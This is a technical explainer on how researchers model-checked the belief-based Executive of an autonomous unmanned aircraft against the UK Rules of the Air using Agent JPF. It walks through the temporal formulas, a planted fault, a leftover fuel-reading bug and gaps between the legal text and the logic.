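The modular design also lets an experimenter remove a subsystem. Removing the air traffic control unit, for instance, shows how the aircraft behaves when somebody disrupts its communications.

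Between the 2011 and 2014 versions, the decision to turn right moved from the Executive to the planner. In the 2014 version, the Executive switches to the emergency avoid phase, and the planner works out a route that takes the aircraft to the right of the intruder.

### A head-on encounter, step by step

The 2011 paper prints eight of the 44 plans, enough to follow one encounter from the sensor message to the evasive turn. Suppose another aircraft approaches head-on just as the navigation manager requests a change of heading.

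1. The Executive adds the belief *normalFlight*. This triggers a plan that deletes the last message from the sensor unit and polls the unit for a new one.
2. The sensor unit replies that an object is approaching, and the Executive stores the reply as *su(objAppr)*. The new belief triggers a plan that deletes the navigation manager's last message and polls the navigation manager.
3. The navigation manager asks for a change of heading, which the Executive stores as *nm(changeHeading)*. The next plan's guard requires a sensor report and no existing goal to decide about this pair of messages. Both conditions are true, so the Executive adds the goal *makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading)*.
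4. The plan for this goal requires the belief *normalFlight*. Its only deed is to add another goal, *handleObjAppr*, which means dealing with the approaching object. If the navigation manager had reported that the heading was fine, a sister plan would have added the same goal. This is where the programmers gave collision avoidance priority over navigation.
5. The plan for *handleObjAppr* checks that the agent still believes it is in normal flight and looks up its current direction. It then deletes *normalFlight*, replaces the old direction with *right*, and adds the beliefs *emergencyAvoid* and *objectIsApproaching*. Its last deed is to start polling again, so that the Executive can find out what the other aircraft does next.

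The lock stays on while the agent replaces the old direction. Without it, the agent could switch to another intention after deleting *direction(left)* but before adding *direction(right)*, while its database contained no direction.

The evasive turn in this listing consists entirely of changes to the belief database. None of the deeds sends a command to the flight controls, which the 2011 model does not include. *direction(right)* therefore records the Executive's decision, and it would stay in the database even if a real aircraft's controls had jammed.

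The evasive turn also depends on the navigation manager. In the printed plans, the Executive decides only after the navigation manager has replied, even when the sensor unit has already reported an aircraft straight ahead. If the navigation manager stopped replying, the turn would be delayed indefinitely, unless one of the unprinted plans covers that case.

### The three rules as statements about belief

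To check the agent, the researchers rewrote their three formulas with the belief operator. B(exec, p) is true when the Executive's belief database contains p, whether or not p is true of the world. The head-on rule becomes

□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right)))

Whenever the Executive believes an object is approaching, it also believes its direction is to the right. The left-turn rule becomes

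□((B(exec, changeHeading) ∧ B(exec, nearAerodrome) ∧ ¬B(exec, toldOtherwise)) ⇒ ¬B(exec, direction(right)))

and the taxi rule becomes

□(B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))

The taxi formula in the technical report has a stray ¬ before its last term, so as printed it lets the Executive taxi only if it does *not* believe it has clearance. The conference paper removes the symbol.

AJPF found that the agent satisfied all three formulas. The meaning of this result depends on when the program adds each belief, which the listing shows for the head-on rule. The table traces the last plan in the encounter, starting from a left turn.

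| Latest deed | Direction in database | *objectIsApproaching* in database | Head-on formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete *normalFlight* | left | no | true |
| delete old direction | no entry | no | true |
| add *direction(right)* | right | no | true |
| add *emergencyAvoid* | right | no | true |
| add *objectIsApproaching* | right | yes | true |

The Executive records the approaching object only after setting its direction to the right. This order matters because the formula, like its PROMELA counterpart, allows no time to react. Dennis writes that AJPF by default creates a new state each time the agent advances its reasoning cycle. Under that setting, AJPF would report a violation if a programmer moved *objectIsApproaching* to the front of the list.

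Because of this order, the formula is a good test of what happens *after* the turn begins. It would be false if another plan changed the direction to left while *objectIsApproaching* was still in the database.

The formula is a poor test of whether the turn begins at all, because an agent that ignored its sensor completely would satisfy it. If the last plan were deleted from the Executive, the sensor unit would still report an aircraft ahead and the Executive would store *su(objAppr)*, but nothing further would happen. The program would never add *objectIsApproaching*, so the left-hand side of the implication would never be true and the formula would hold vacuously in every state.

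The real Executive did not pass vacuously. When the researchers planted an error that made it turn back to the left, AJPF reported a violation of the head-on formula, which is possible only if some run includes the belief *objectIsApproaching*. A more direct safeguard would be to confirm that □¬B(exec, objectIsApproaching) *fails*.

Another remedy is to start from the sensor's message:

□(B(exec, su(objAppr)) ⇒ ◇B(exec, direction(right)))

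This formula is not in the 2011 papers. It requires the Executive to turn right eventually whenever it has stored a report of an approaching object, so the agent with the missing plan would violate it unless it turned right for some other reason. The ◇ is necessary because, in the listing, the Executive stores the report several steps before it changes direction. An Executive that never polled the sensor unit would still satisfy the formula, because it would never store a report.

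The taxi formula has a similar weakness. It compares two beliefs, so a faulty program that started the aircraft moving without adding the belief *taxiing* would satisfy it. AJPF's property language also has an operator for actions, which Dennis defines as true when the agent's action was the last to change the environment. A formula linking the act of taxiing to the belief in clearance would remove this weakness.

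### The missing exception

The PROMELA version of the left-turn formula included ¬objectIsApproaching on its left-hand side, so that the aircraft could turn right near an aerodrome to avoid a collision. The belief version, as printed, lacks this exception.

Without it, the head-on and left-turn formulas contradict each other in any state where the Executive believes *objectIsApproaching*, *changeHeading* and *nearAerodrome* but not *toldOtherwise*. Both can hold for the whole program only if it never reaches such a state, which means that the following must also be true (∨ means "or"):

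□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ (¬B(exec, changeHeading) ∨ ¬B(exec, nearAerodrome) ∨ B(exec, toldOtherwise)))

Whenever the Executive believes that it is near an aerodrome and that an object is approaching, it must not believe that it is changing heading unless it also believes that it has been told otherwise.

The printed plans partly explain how the program could do this. In the encounter above, the navigation manager's request entered the database as *nm(changeHeading)*, a different entry from *changeHeading*. The Executive then went straight to avoiding the object, and no printed deed added *changeHeading* itself.

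The case is harder if the aircraft is already turning left near an aerodrome when the alert arrives. *changeHeading* is presumably in the database by then, and the plan for *handleObjAppr* does not delete it. If that plan ran, it would add *direction(right)* and make the left-turn formula false. AJPF reported no violation, and the published text does not make clear why. Perhaps an unprinted plan deletes *changeHeading* first. Or the Executive may give up the belief *normalFlight* while it turns, in which case the guard would block the printed plan and another plan would have to handle the approaching aircraft.

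Alternatively, the team may have checked a formula that included the exception and left the exception out in print. A single writing error seems unlikely, though, because the technical report and the conference paper both omit it, and Fisher and colleagues omit it again when they restate the rule in English.

If the researchers checked the printed version, they checked a stricter requirement than their own reading of the rules. An Executive would fail it by breaking off a left turn to avoid a collision while still believing that it had a heading change to complete, although a sensible pilot would do the same. Adding ¬B(exec, objectIsApproaching) to the left-hand side would restore the exception.

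## How the model checker searches the agent, and the errors it found

The Gwendolen interpreter, a Java program, reads Gwendolen plans and carries them out. A tool that explores every run of a Java program can therefore also explore every run of the Executive. NASA's Ames Research Center had already developed such a tool, Java PathFinder (JPF). Agent JPF (AJPF) adds both a toolkit of Java classes for building interpreters and the property language in which the researchers wrote their belief formulas.

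### The search, step by step

Java programs normally run on a virtual machine, which carries out their compiled instructions one by one. JPF has its own virtual machine, which can also store the state of a running program and return to it later. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe how AJPF uses it. The Executive and its simulated surroundings run on this machine as one program, and the search goes roughly as follows:

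1. The interpreter takes the Executive through one reasoning cycle.
2. AJPF looks up the beliefs, goals or actions that the formula mentions and records which of them are present.
3. It uses this record to advance an automaton, a small diagram that represents the formula.
4. JPF compares the program's new state with the states it has stored. If the state is new, JPF stores it and the run continues. If JPF has already been there, it abandons the path.
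5. Where the environment could supply more than one input, JPF notes the alternatives, picks one and carries on.
6. At the end of a path, JPF backtracks. It restores the most recent state that still has an untried alternative, and tries that.

The search ends when AJPF finds a violation or has no alternatives left.

Comparing states works only if equivalent situations are stored identically in memory. A counter that increased in every cycle would make each state unique, so JPF would never recognise a state it had already visited. The developers therefore mark such variables so that JPF ignores them. They also group some instructions, such as those that set up the agents, into blocks that JPF treats as a single step. AJPF usually tests the formula only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it would miss a violation that began and ended within one cycle.

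### How a formula becomes an automaton

A temporal formula describes a whole run, which may go on forever, but AJPF works through one state at a time. The automaton lets AJPF check the formula state by state by representing the runs that satisfy the formula's negation. If any run of the program is also a run of this automaton, the program violates the formula.

*Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides by Fisher and Dennis, uses a tiny program as an example. The program picks a whole number x from 1 to 4, then moves x one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2), which means that x is eventually 2. The negation is □(x ≠ 2), and its automaton has a single state, where it can stay only while x is not 2. The program has four possible runs: 2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2. Each reaches 2, where the automaton has no permitted move, so no run violates the requirement.

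Suppose the programmer had forgotten the line that raises x when it is below 2. A run that started at 1 would stay at 1, and the automaton would stay in the same state. The checker can detect this without following the run forever. Once a combination of program state and automaton state recurs, the checker has found a loop that the program can repeat endlessly without x ever becoming 2.

Automata of this kind, which describe infinite runs, are called Büchi automata. Combining one with the whole program in advance could produce an enormous diagram, so AJPF advances the two together and builds only the combinations it reaches.

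AJPF can find a violation of the 2011 head-on formula without finding a loop. The formula's negation describes a run in which, at some moment, the Executive believes that an object is approaching but does not believe that its direction is to the right, so AJPF can stop at the first such state. A formula that contains ◇ usually fails only through a loop, because until the run loops, the required event might still happen. In both cases, the error trace consists of the states from the start of the program to the violation.

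### Checking the program itself

SPIN checked a PROMELA model that the researchers had written for the purpose, whereas AJPF ran the Executive's own Gwendolen code, which could later fly the simulated aircraft. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster give two advantages of this approach: nobody has to write a separate model, and a regulator receives evidence about the system that will fly rather than an idealised version of it. Checking the code directly also avoids the hand translation that ICAROUS required.

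This applies only to the Executive. The sensors, the air traffic controller and the rest of the aircraft are still models, and a mistake in those models can make a proof worthless even if AJPF runs the agent faithfully.

Checking the program is also very slow. The Gwendolen interpreter runs the plans, JPF's virtual machine runs the interpreter, and an ordinary Java virtual machine runs JPF, which is itself written in Java. A single step of the agent can take a huge number of machine operations as a result. This is one reason AJPF needed minutes or hours to check a rule that SPIN checked in milliseconds. Another is that the PROMELA controller was a simpler program.

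Dennis, Fisher and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using a system in which one robot searches a 5-by-5 grid for rubbish and carries it to another robot, which burns it. They checked a property of this system that earlier researchers had checked with other tools.

| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, with a translation made for one agent language | 236,946 | 18 hours |
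| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF had far fewer states to search than SPIN but took about 500 times as long. SPIN searched roughly 5,000 states a second, and AJPF searched fewer than one. Dennis and colleagues warn that the two Java results are hard to compare because JPF changed between them, but the gap between either result and SPIN's is too large for that change to matter.

The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. For three agents bidding for one task, the searches covered between 79 and 294 states, depending on the property being checked.

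### An environment made only of messages

As in the PROMELA version, the Executive's environment consists only of the messages it can receive. Webster and colleagues call this kind of environment model *implicit* because it includes the alert caused by an intruding aircraft but not the aircraft's position, speed or heading. To write one, a programmer needs to know how the subsystems communicate with the agent, but not aerodynamics.

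The Java code for the environment chooses its messages at random. Fisher and colleagues explain that AJPF treats each random choice as a branch and explores both sides.

Webster and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a sensor that provides one bit of information, whether or not an aircraft is approaching head-on. Trying both values at every opportunity covers everything the sensor could report. Simulating realistic aircraft with speeds and positions could not put the Executive into any new state, and it could make the check less thorough. If none of the simulated aircraft approached head-on, the alert would never come, and AJPF would never examine the plans that deal with it.

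An implicit model includes some sequences that would never occur on a real flight, such as an aircraft appearing and vanishing in alternate cycles. These do no harm if the formula holds, but they make a violation harder to interpret because the error trace may depend on messages that could never arrive in that order. An engineer then has to decide whether to change the agent or restrict the environment.

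Some properties can't be proved if the environment is unrestricted. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person. Nobody can prove that the robot will eventually believe the person is free, because the rubble might never come clear. They therefore add to the formula the assumption that whenever the robot intends to free someone, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. Under that assumption, a message that a survivor has been found eventually leads the robot to believe that the person is free. Stating the assumption in the formula is much better than hiding it in the Java code, because everyone can read and dispute it.

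The 500-foot rule needed a different kind of environment model, one that includes distances.

### The fault the researchers planted

The error that Webster and colleagues planted in 2011 was meant to resemble a typical programming mistake. It removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. When an alert and a request to change heading arrive together, the correct plan adds only the goal *handleObjAppr*. The faulty plan added two goals:

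`+!p handleObjAppr(X), +!p handleChangeHeading(X)`

The Executive therefore began turning right, but because it was near an aerodrome, it then followed the navigation manager's request and turned left. Its database still contained *objectIsApproaching*, but its direction was no longer *right*, so AJPF reported a violation of the head-on formula.

This fault appears only when the two messages coincide. A few test flights could easily miss that combination, but AJPF routinely tests it.

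The experiment, though, is modest evidence of what the method can do, because the researchers already had a formula that required a right turn and chose a fault that made the aircraft turn left.

### The fuel reading that stayed in the database

The 2014 article describes a fault that nobody had planted. The team had flown the Executive through a detect-and-avoid scenario in the flight simulator and then ran AJPF on their list of properties. Most held, but some did not. Webster and colleagues follow one of the failures in detail, property 23:

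□(B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)) ⇒ ◇¬B(exec, fuel(level, L, N)))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. The Executive must eventually delete every fuel reading in its database. Otherwise an old reading could remain beside a new one, and the Executive might use the wrong figure and approve a route without enough fuel for it.

AJPF reported a violation on 12 September 2012, after visiting 28 new states in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. It had not backtracked, so the fault was on the first path it tried. It had returned once to a state it had already visited. This was presumably the loop that a violation of this formula requires, with the mission over, the Executive still polling its subsystems, and the fuel reading unchanged.

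The error message itself gave little help beyond the fact that a bad run existed. The researchers repeated the check in a slower "verbose" mode, which prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at every stage. In the state that caused the error, the belief database included these entries:

- `location(sumburgh)`
- `destination(sumburgh)`
- `flightPhase(waitingAtRamp)`
- `fuel(level,200,2)`

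After the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh and taxied to the ramp, it still had a fuel reading of 200 litres, which Webster and colleagues attribute to the second fuel message. They first suspected the approach and landing plans, since these were the last to check the fuel, but those plans were correct. One requested a reading after landing, and another deleted a reading once the Executive had passed the figure to the route planner.

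The researchers then went through the rest of the code. The Executive received a fuel reading before taxiing out, before the approach, and before taxiing to the ramp at the destination, but it deleted a reading at only two of these points. The missing deletion was at the start of the mission, one flight earlier than the state in which AJPF had reported the error.

The leftover reading came from the second message, although the missing deletion concerned the first, probably because the deletions do not specify a message. In the printed landing plan, the variables F and N match any fuel reading in the database, so with two readings present the plan could select either one. Three readings and two deletions leave one reading over, but not necessarily the oldest. The same plan sends F to the route planner, so the Executive could have planned with an out-of-date figure, as the researchers feared.

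The repair was a single deed, `-fuel(level,F,N)`, in a plan that runs after the Executive has received its taxi route. The team checked the property again the next day, and AJPF found no errors.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a visited state | 1 | 261 |
| Backtracks | 0 | 625 |
| Greatest depth of search | 27 | 37 |

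The successful run took about 21 times as long because AJPF could not stop early and had to try every alternative on every path. Counting new states and returns together, the run before the repair took 29 steps and the run after it took 626, or between 11 and 12 seconds a step in both runs.

### Why the simulated flights had missed it

Webster and colleagues explain that the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel for the scenario, so the Executive correctly concluded that it could complete the mission whichever reading it used, and the flight looked normal. The fault might have been noticed if the aircraft had been minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to approach and land, because an old reading could then have led the Executive to carry on.

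The leftover reading was probably in the database at the end of every complete simulated mission, since AJPF found it on the first path it tried, without any unusual combination of messages. Anyone who had printed the Executive's beliefs after one such flight could have seen it. AJPF therefore found this fault mainly because the formula directed attention to the database rather than the flight path. The exhaustive search became useful the next day, when it established that the repair worked on all the other paths too.

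Property 23 is a rule of good programming practice. Nothing in the Rules of the Air corresponds to it, so somebody had to think of it. It is also too weak for the hazard, because it only requires the Executive to delete each reading *eventually*, which allows two readings to overlap for a while. A formula requiring that the Executive never hold two different fuel readings at once would address the hazard directly.

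The repaired Executive deletes its first fuel reading only after it has a taxi route, and in the printed plans it requests that route only after air traffic control has granted clearance. If the simulated controller could refuse forever, the aircraft could wait at the ramp indefinitely with the same reading in its database, and property 23 would fail. AJPF found no such path in the successful run, so either an unprinted plan deletes the reading while the aircraft waits, or the simulated controller always grants clearance eventually. The latter would be a reasonable assumption, but it would mean that AJPF had not tried every conceivable sequence of messages.

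### Agent JPF since 2014

Agent JPF is still in use as part of a larger package, the MCAPL framework. Louise Dennis, now at the University of Manchester, maintains the software and published it in a peer-reviewed journal as Dennis (2018), *The MCAPL Framework including the Agent Infrastructure Layer an Agent Java Pathfinder*. Version 7 came out in July 2024, and the release page, *The MCAPL Framework* (2024), lists the development status as "Active".

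AJPF still extends Java PathFinder and checks temporal formulas about an agent's beliefs and goals. According to the MCAPL Project's code repository, the package around it now also includes a variant of Gwendolen for autonomous space software, another for ethical reasoning, and a tool for verifying agents written in a Python-based language.

Some of the changes address the slowness. In 2011 Dennis, Fisher and colleagues hoped to hand parts of the work to the computer's ordinary Java virtual machine, which is much faster than JPF's, but their first attempts were inconclusive. The repository now contains alternative versions of some methods that hand work to the ordinary machine during model checking.

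AJPF can also hand the checking of formulas to other tools, using an extension that Dennis and colleagues published in 2018. Normally AJPF explores the program afresh for every property, and it spends most of its time building a map of the program's states and transitions. With the extension, it builds the map once and exports it to SPIN or PRISM, which then check the formulas. A single check may be no faster, but for an engineer with 23 properties to check, AJPF would explore the program once instead of 23 times. PRISM also allows for probabilities, as in the 2011 sensor experiment.

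Exporting to SPIN also gives more reason to trust the result. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that AJPF's own formula-checking code has much weaker assurance than SPIN's, which has been in use for decades. A regulator would want the tool itself qualified before accepting its results.

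## Turning the rules into formulas: where text and logic differ

Even a fully qualified model checker tests only the formula it is given. In 2014, Webster and colleagues took seven requirements from the Rules of the Air, and AJPF confirmed that the Executive satisfied the formulas for all of them. For each requirement, they give the legal text, the formula and a short note on why they consider the translation adequate. A later property in the article covers the 500-foot rule again, using real distances. They assume throughout that the sensors are accurate.

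| Rule in brief | Formula in words | Left to other components |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right | If the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoid phase | Sensor: detecting the intruder. Planner: a route to the right. Flight control: flying that route |
| 2. The commander takes all possible measures to avoid a collision | Same as 1 | Designers and planner: which measures exist |
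| 3. No flying so close to other aircraft that there is a danger of collision | Same as 1 | Planner: routes that stay clear of traffic |
| 4. No taxiing without permission | If the Executive believes it is taxiing, lining up or taking off, it believes it has clearance to do so | Radio link: whether clearance was given. Planner: only cleared routes. Flight control: not taking off when told to taxi |
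| 5. No flying within 500 feet of people, vessels, vehicles or structures | If the Executive has a 500-foot alert in flight, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoid phase | Sensor: measuring distance and raising the alert in time |
| 6. No flying below 1,000 feet over a town | Same as 5, with a 1,000-foot alert | Sensor: height, obstacles and the edges of towns |
| 7. No setting off without radio contact for an aerodrome in a control zone where poor weather is expected | If the Executive is at the ramp and believes these conditions hold, it believes it is at the ramp for ever | Environment unit: the weather. Flight control: staying put |

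### One formula for three collision duties

In *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*, the right turn is rule 10, the duty to take "all possible measures" is rule 8(1) and the ban on flying dangerously close is rule 8(2). Webster and colleagues translate all three as

□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

The 2014 formula is in one respect better than the 2011 head-on formula, which an Executive could satisfy while ignoring its sensor. The 2014 formula requires a response when the Executive believes there is an intruder. If that belief comes straight from the sensor's report, as it presumably does, AJPF would catch a missing plan.

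However, the formula no longer mentions the right turn. Webster and colleagues defend this by noting that the design leaves the direction of the turn to the planner. But the formula would still hold if the planner's programmer had confused left and right. Rule 10 tells a pilot only to turn right, so the defence is incomplete without separate evidence about the planner.

For "all possible measures", they argue that always choosing this phase is sufficient because the Executive has no other way to avoid a collision. On this reading, the fewer measures the designers provide, the easier the duty is to meet. An aircraft that could only flash its lights would comply by flashing them. The Executive also had a link to air traffic control and could at least have told the controller. The formula does establish that the Executive never permanently withholds the one manoeuvre it has, but whether one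 manoeuvre is enough depends on the aircraft's design.

The proximity rule is meant to prevent danger, but the formula describes a reaction to danger that already exists. Webster and colleagues assume that the planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. They call this an additional layer of protection, but for rule 8(2) it is the main one. A direct translation of the rule would have the form □¬(too close), which requires a model with distances.

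The formula can also require a manoeuvre that the Rules forbid. When two aircraft converge, rule 9 requires the one that has the other on its right to give way, and rule 8(5) requires the aircraft with right of way to maintain its course and speed. If an intruder converges from the left, its pilot should give way and will expect the unmanned aircraft to carry on. Webster and colleagues write that the Executive responds the same way whatever direction the intruder comes from, so it might start an avoidance manoeuvre before the other pilot has had a chance to give way. Rule 8(1) would justify this manoeuvre if the other pilot failed to act, but the formula does not distinguish that case from one in which the pilot has not yet had the chance.

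The proof also does not cover the whole flight. According to a note on a later property, the Executive polls the detect-and-avoid sensor only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases. During take-off and approach, where Rules 8 and 10 also apply, it would receive no new report of an intruder, so the formula could hold without any avoidance.

### "Eventually" has no deadline

The formula would hold even if the Executive switched to the emergency-avoid phase only after the two aircraft had collided. The model contains no collisions, so the run would continue. One manoeuvre can also count for several intruders. If the Executive ignored an aircraft in the morning and avoided another in the afternoon, the formula would be true for both, because the emergency-avoid phase came at some point after each sighting.

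Two aircraft flying towards each other at 160 knots each close at about 540 feet per second, so a five-second delay brings them about 2,700 feet closer together.

The notes on the collision properties give no reason for the missing deadline. Elsewhere in the article, Webster and colleagues suggest model checkers such as Uppaal, whose formulas can include a time limit such as "within 5 seconds", but for a different rule. Adding a limit to the collision formula would also require a model that includes time. AJPF follows the Executive's reasoning cycles, and the length of a cycle depends on the computer. An engineer could estimate the maximum delay by multiplying the largest number of cycles between the sensor's report and the change of phase by the longest time a cycle takes on the flight computer.

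Without such a calculation, the proof rules out only an Executive that never responds. This is useful, because a missing plan or an endless loop could cause that fault, but each of the three collision rules requires much more.

### Clearance on record and clearance in fact

Rule 40 covers only taxiing, but the team wrote three formulas for it, one each for taxiing, lining up and taking off. They share a pattern:

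□(B(exec, takeOff) ⇒ B(exec, takeOffClearanceGiven))

Webster and colleagues explain that the Executive will not believe it is doing any of these things unless it believes it has clearance. They also assume that the planner generates only routes for which clearance exists and that the flight control system carries them out correctly.

Neither assumption concerns the clearance itself, which the controller may have refused, withdrawn or given to an aircraft with a similar call sign. The first of the printed plans unconditionally adds the content of any message from another agent to the belief database, so a false message that the controller had granted clearance would become a belief. The formula would then hold while the aircraft taxied without permission. The defence is good enough to show that the program never proceeds without a clearance on record, but showing that the aircraft obeys the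 rule would also need evidence that the record is true.

The formulas may also miss taxiing after landing. The Executive has a separate phase, *taxyingDestination*, for the journey from the runway to the ramp, but the taxi formula covers only *taxying*. The six printed plans that take the aircraft from touchdown to the ramp send messages to the vehicle, fuel, navigation and planning subsystems, but none to air traffic control. Rule 40 applies at both the departure and destination aerodromes. Unless an unprinted plan obtains permission, the simulated aircraft breaks the rule after every landing, and none of the 23 properties would detect it.

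### Two height rules reduced to alerts

In *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*, the 500-foot rule prohibits low flying near people, vessels, vehicles and structures. Webster and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that 500 feet is also a safe distance from other aircraft. Their note describes the alert as a warning about "another airspace user", which excludes structures such as cranes. The formula therefore represents a sensible rule of the team's own rather than the one they quote.

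The formula applies only when the Executive does not believe it is waiting, taxiing, taking off or landing. The last two exceptions match the law, because rule 6 exempts aircraft from the 500-foot rule during take-off and landing. The formula leaves out other exemptions, such as written permission from the CAA, which only makes it stricter.

The 1,000-foot formula differs only in the name of the alert. Webster and colleagues defend it with "similar assumptions", but the response is also a problem here. They describe the planner as steering right around an intruder in the emergency-avoid phase. An aircraft that is too low over a town usually needs to climb, and a right turn might take it over more of the town. The planner might respond differently to this alert, but the article does not describe a different response.

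The rule sets the minimum height at 1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle within 600 metres and applies only over a congested area, so the detect-and-avoid sensor would need a map of towns and tall structures to raise *alert1000* correctly. AJPF checked only that the Executive responds to the alert, which is a small part of complying with the rule.

### Waiting at the ramp for ever

Rule 7(3) applies to an aircraft that cannot contact air traffic control at its destination by radio. It must not set off for a destination in a control zone, which is controlled airspace extending up from the ground, if weather reports and forecasts indicate visibility below 10 km or a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet on arrival.

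The printed formula is long. If *atRamp* stands for the belief that the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, and *unfit* for the beliefs about the radio, the control zone and the weather, it becomes

□((atRamp ∧ unfit) ⇒ □atRamp)

The full version also requires that the aircraft is not already at its destination, where it waits at a ramp too.

The second □ makes the formula stricter than the law. If the fog lifts after an hour, or somebody repairs the radio, rule 7 allows the aircraft to leave, but the formula requires it to stay at the ramp for the rest of the run. The formula also omits the exception in rule 7(4), which allows the aircraft to go if the destination's air traffic control unit has given it permission to enter the aerodrome's traffic zone. Webster and colleagues quote the words "Subject to paragraph (4)" but do not translate that paragraph.

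They consider the formula adequate as long as the sensors are correct and the flight control system does not move the aircraft without an order. These assumptions explain why the aircraft would stay at the ramp, but not why it should stay there for ever. The mistake endangers nobody, since the aircraft stays parked, but it still makes the formula a bad test because an Executive that waited for the fog to lift and then left would fail.

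AJPF reported no violation, possibly because the Executive never leaves after a report of bad weather or because the simulated weather never improves. Or the simulated environment may never report bad weather, in which case the formula held vacuously.

A closer translation uses the operator U, "until":

□((atRamp ∧ unfit) ⇒ ((atRamp U ¬unfit) ∨ □atRamp))

The aircraft stays at the ramp until the conditions no longer apply. The last part is necessary because *p* U *q* holds only if *q* eventually becomes true, and nobody can guarantee that the weather will improve. To include rule 7(4), *unfit* would also need the condition that the Executive has no permission from the destination.

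### A stray negation

In the 2011 technical report, Webster and colleagues print the clearance property for the Gwendolen agent as

□(B(exec, taxiing) ⇒ ¬B(exec, taxiClearanceGiven))

The SPIN and PRISM versions of the property in the same report have no ¬, and neither does the agent version in Webster and colleagues' conference paper from later that year.

AJPF almost certainly never checked the misprinted formula. An Executive that stored its clearance and then taxied would violate that formula, yet the technical report records that the agent passed. Only an Executive that never taxied could satisfy both the misprinted formula and the correct one.

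A mistake of this kind is easy to catch because it makes a good program fail. Mistakes that make a formula too weak are more dangerous because they can let a faulty program pass. If somebody had typed *taxiClearanceRequested* instead of *taxiClearanceGiven*, an Executive that asked for clearance and taxied without waiting for the answer would have satisfied the formula.

The 2014 article has some smaller discrepancies. The weather formula includes *controlZone(D)* without a belief operator, although the note beneath it describes a belief. The height formulas make an exception for a phase called *landing*, while the printed plans call the phase after touchdown *landed*. The clearance formulas use the names *taxying* and *taxiClearanceGiven*, but the printed plans store the phase as *flightPhase(…)* and apparently store the clearance as *atc(tcg,R)*. The names may just be shorthand for readers.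 But if the team had given AJPF a formula whose left-hand side used a name that the Executive never stores, the formula would have passed every time.

Webster and colleagues wrote in the conference paper that the properties would need validating against the required standards of behaviour. In 2014 they said they were assuming the translation was accurate, admitted that nobody could take this for granted, and suggested KAOS, a method for deriving detailed requirements from goals. A precaution that takes less work is to break the program deliberately for each formula and confirm that AJPF reports a violation, as the team did for the head-on rule in 2011.

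### The same rules in 2026

*The Rules of the Air Regulations 2015* (2015) revoked the 2007 Regulations on 30 April 2015, because most of those rules had moved to the Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA). SERA is part of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which the UK kept in amended form after leaving the EU. The 2015 Regulations add some national rules.

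The shared collision formula could stay as it is, though its weaknesses would remain. The head-on rule is almost unchanged, and the proximity rule now refers to a "collision hazard" instead of a danger of collision. The duty to take "all possible measures" has become a responsibility to take whatever action "will best avert collision". This makes it harder to argue that the Executive has only one option, because the team would have to show that the planner's route is the best available. SERA.3201 also expressly includes manoeuvres based on advice from an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which warns pilots about aircraft that carry transponders. None of the Executive's seven subsystems provides such advice. If the aircraft carried ACAS, the Executive would need a new kind of message, and the team would need a formula for how the Executive responds to it.

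The taxi rule is now two rules, depending on whether the aerodrome has air traffic control. If it does, SERA.8015 requires clearance from the control tower to taxi on the manoeuvring area. If it doesn't, rule 12 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2015* requires permission from the person in charge or the flight information centre to taxi on the apron or the manoeuvring area. The taxi formula can keep its form if *taxiClearanceGiven* means permission from the right authority for that aerodrome.

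The three clearance formulas would need an addition for runways. SERA.3210 requires a taxiing aircraft at a controlled aerodrome to stop at every runway holding position unless the tower has explicitly cleared it to enter or cross the runway. An Executive with a general taxi clearance could cross a runway without violating any of the formulas.

SERA.8015 also partly addresses the difference between a believed clearance and a real one. When a controller gives a voice clearance to enter, cross or take off from a runway, the crew must read it back, and the controller must listen and correct any mistake. A formula could require the Executive to read back its clearance before entering the runway, which would give the controller a chance to correct a false belief.

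The 500-foot formula needs rewriting. For flights under visual flight rules, where the pilot navigates and avoids traffic by looking out, SERA.5005 now sets a minimum *height* of 500 feet above the ground or water, and above the highest obstacle within 500 feet of the aircraft. This minimum does not depend on an alert about another airspace user. The old wording survives in places, such as a CAA general permission for certain daytime flights below that height, which requires pilots to stay 500 feet from people, vessels, vehicles and structures.

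The 1,000-foot formula can keep its form, but the conditions for the alert have changed. The rule now covers open-air assemblies as well as congested areas, and "highest fixed obstacle" has become "highest obstacle". Flights under instrument flight rules have different limits. Unless the state has set its own minimum altitude, they must stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 8 km, or 2,000 feet in mountainous areas. Both height formulas would therefore have to depend on which flight rules the aircraft is following.

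The weather formula would change most. Under SERA.5005, a visual flight needs a special clearance from air traffic control to take off or land at an aerodrome in a control zone when the reported ceiling there is below 1,500 feet or the visibility is below 5 km, half the old visibility limit. The test no longer includes whether the aircraft can contact its destination by radio. Rule 25 of the 2015 Regulations requires an aircraft without radio equipment to have authorisation to fly in certain classes of controlled airspace, but it does not mention an aircraft whose radio has failed.

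The new weather rule is easier to formalize because it applies at the moment of take-off or landing. The take-off part could be

□(A(exec, takeOff) ⇒ (¬B(exec, belowMinima) ∨ B(exec, specialClearance)))

where A is AJPF's operator for actions. If the weather improves, the aircraft may leave, so the formula needs neither a second □ nor "until".

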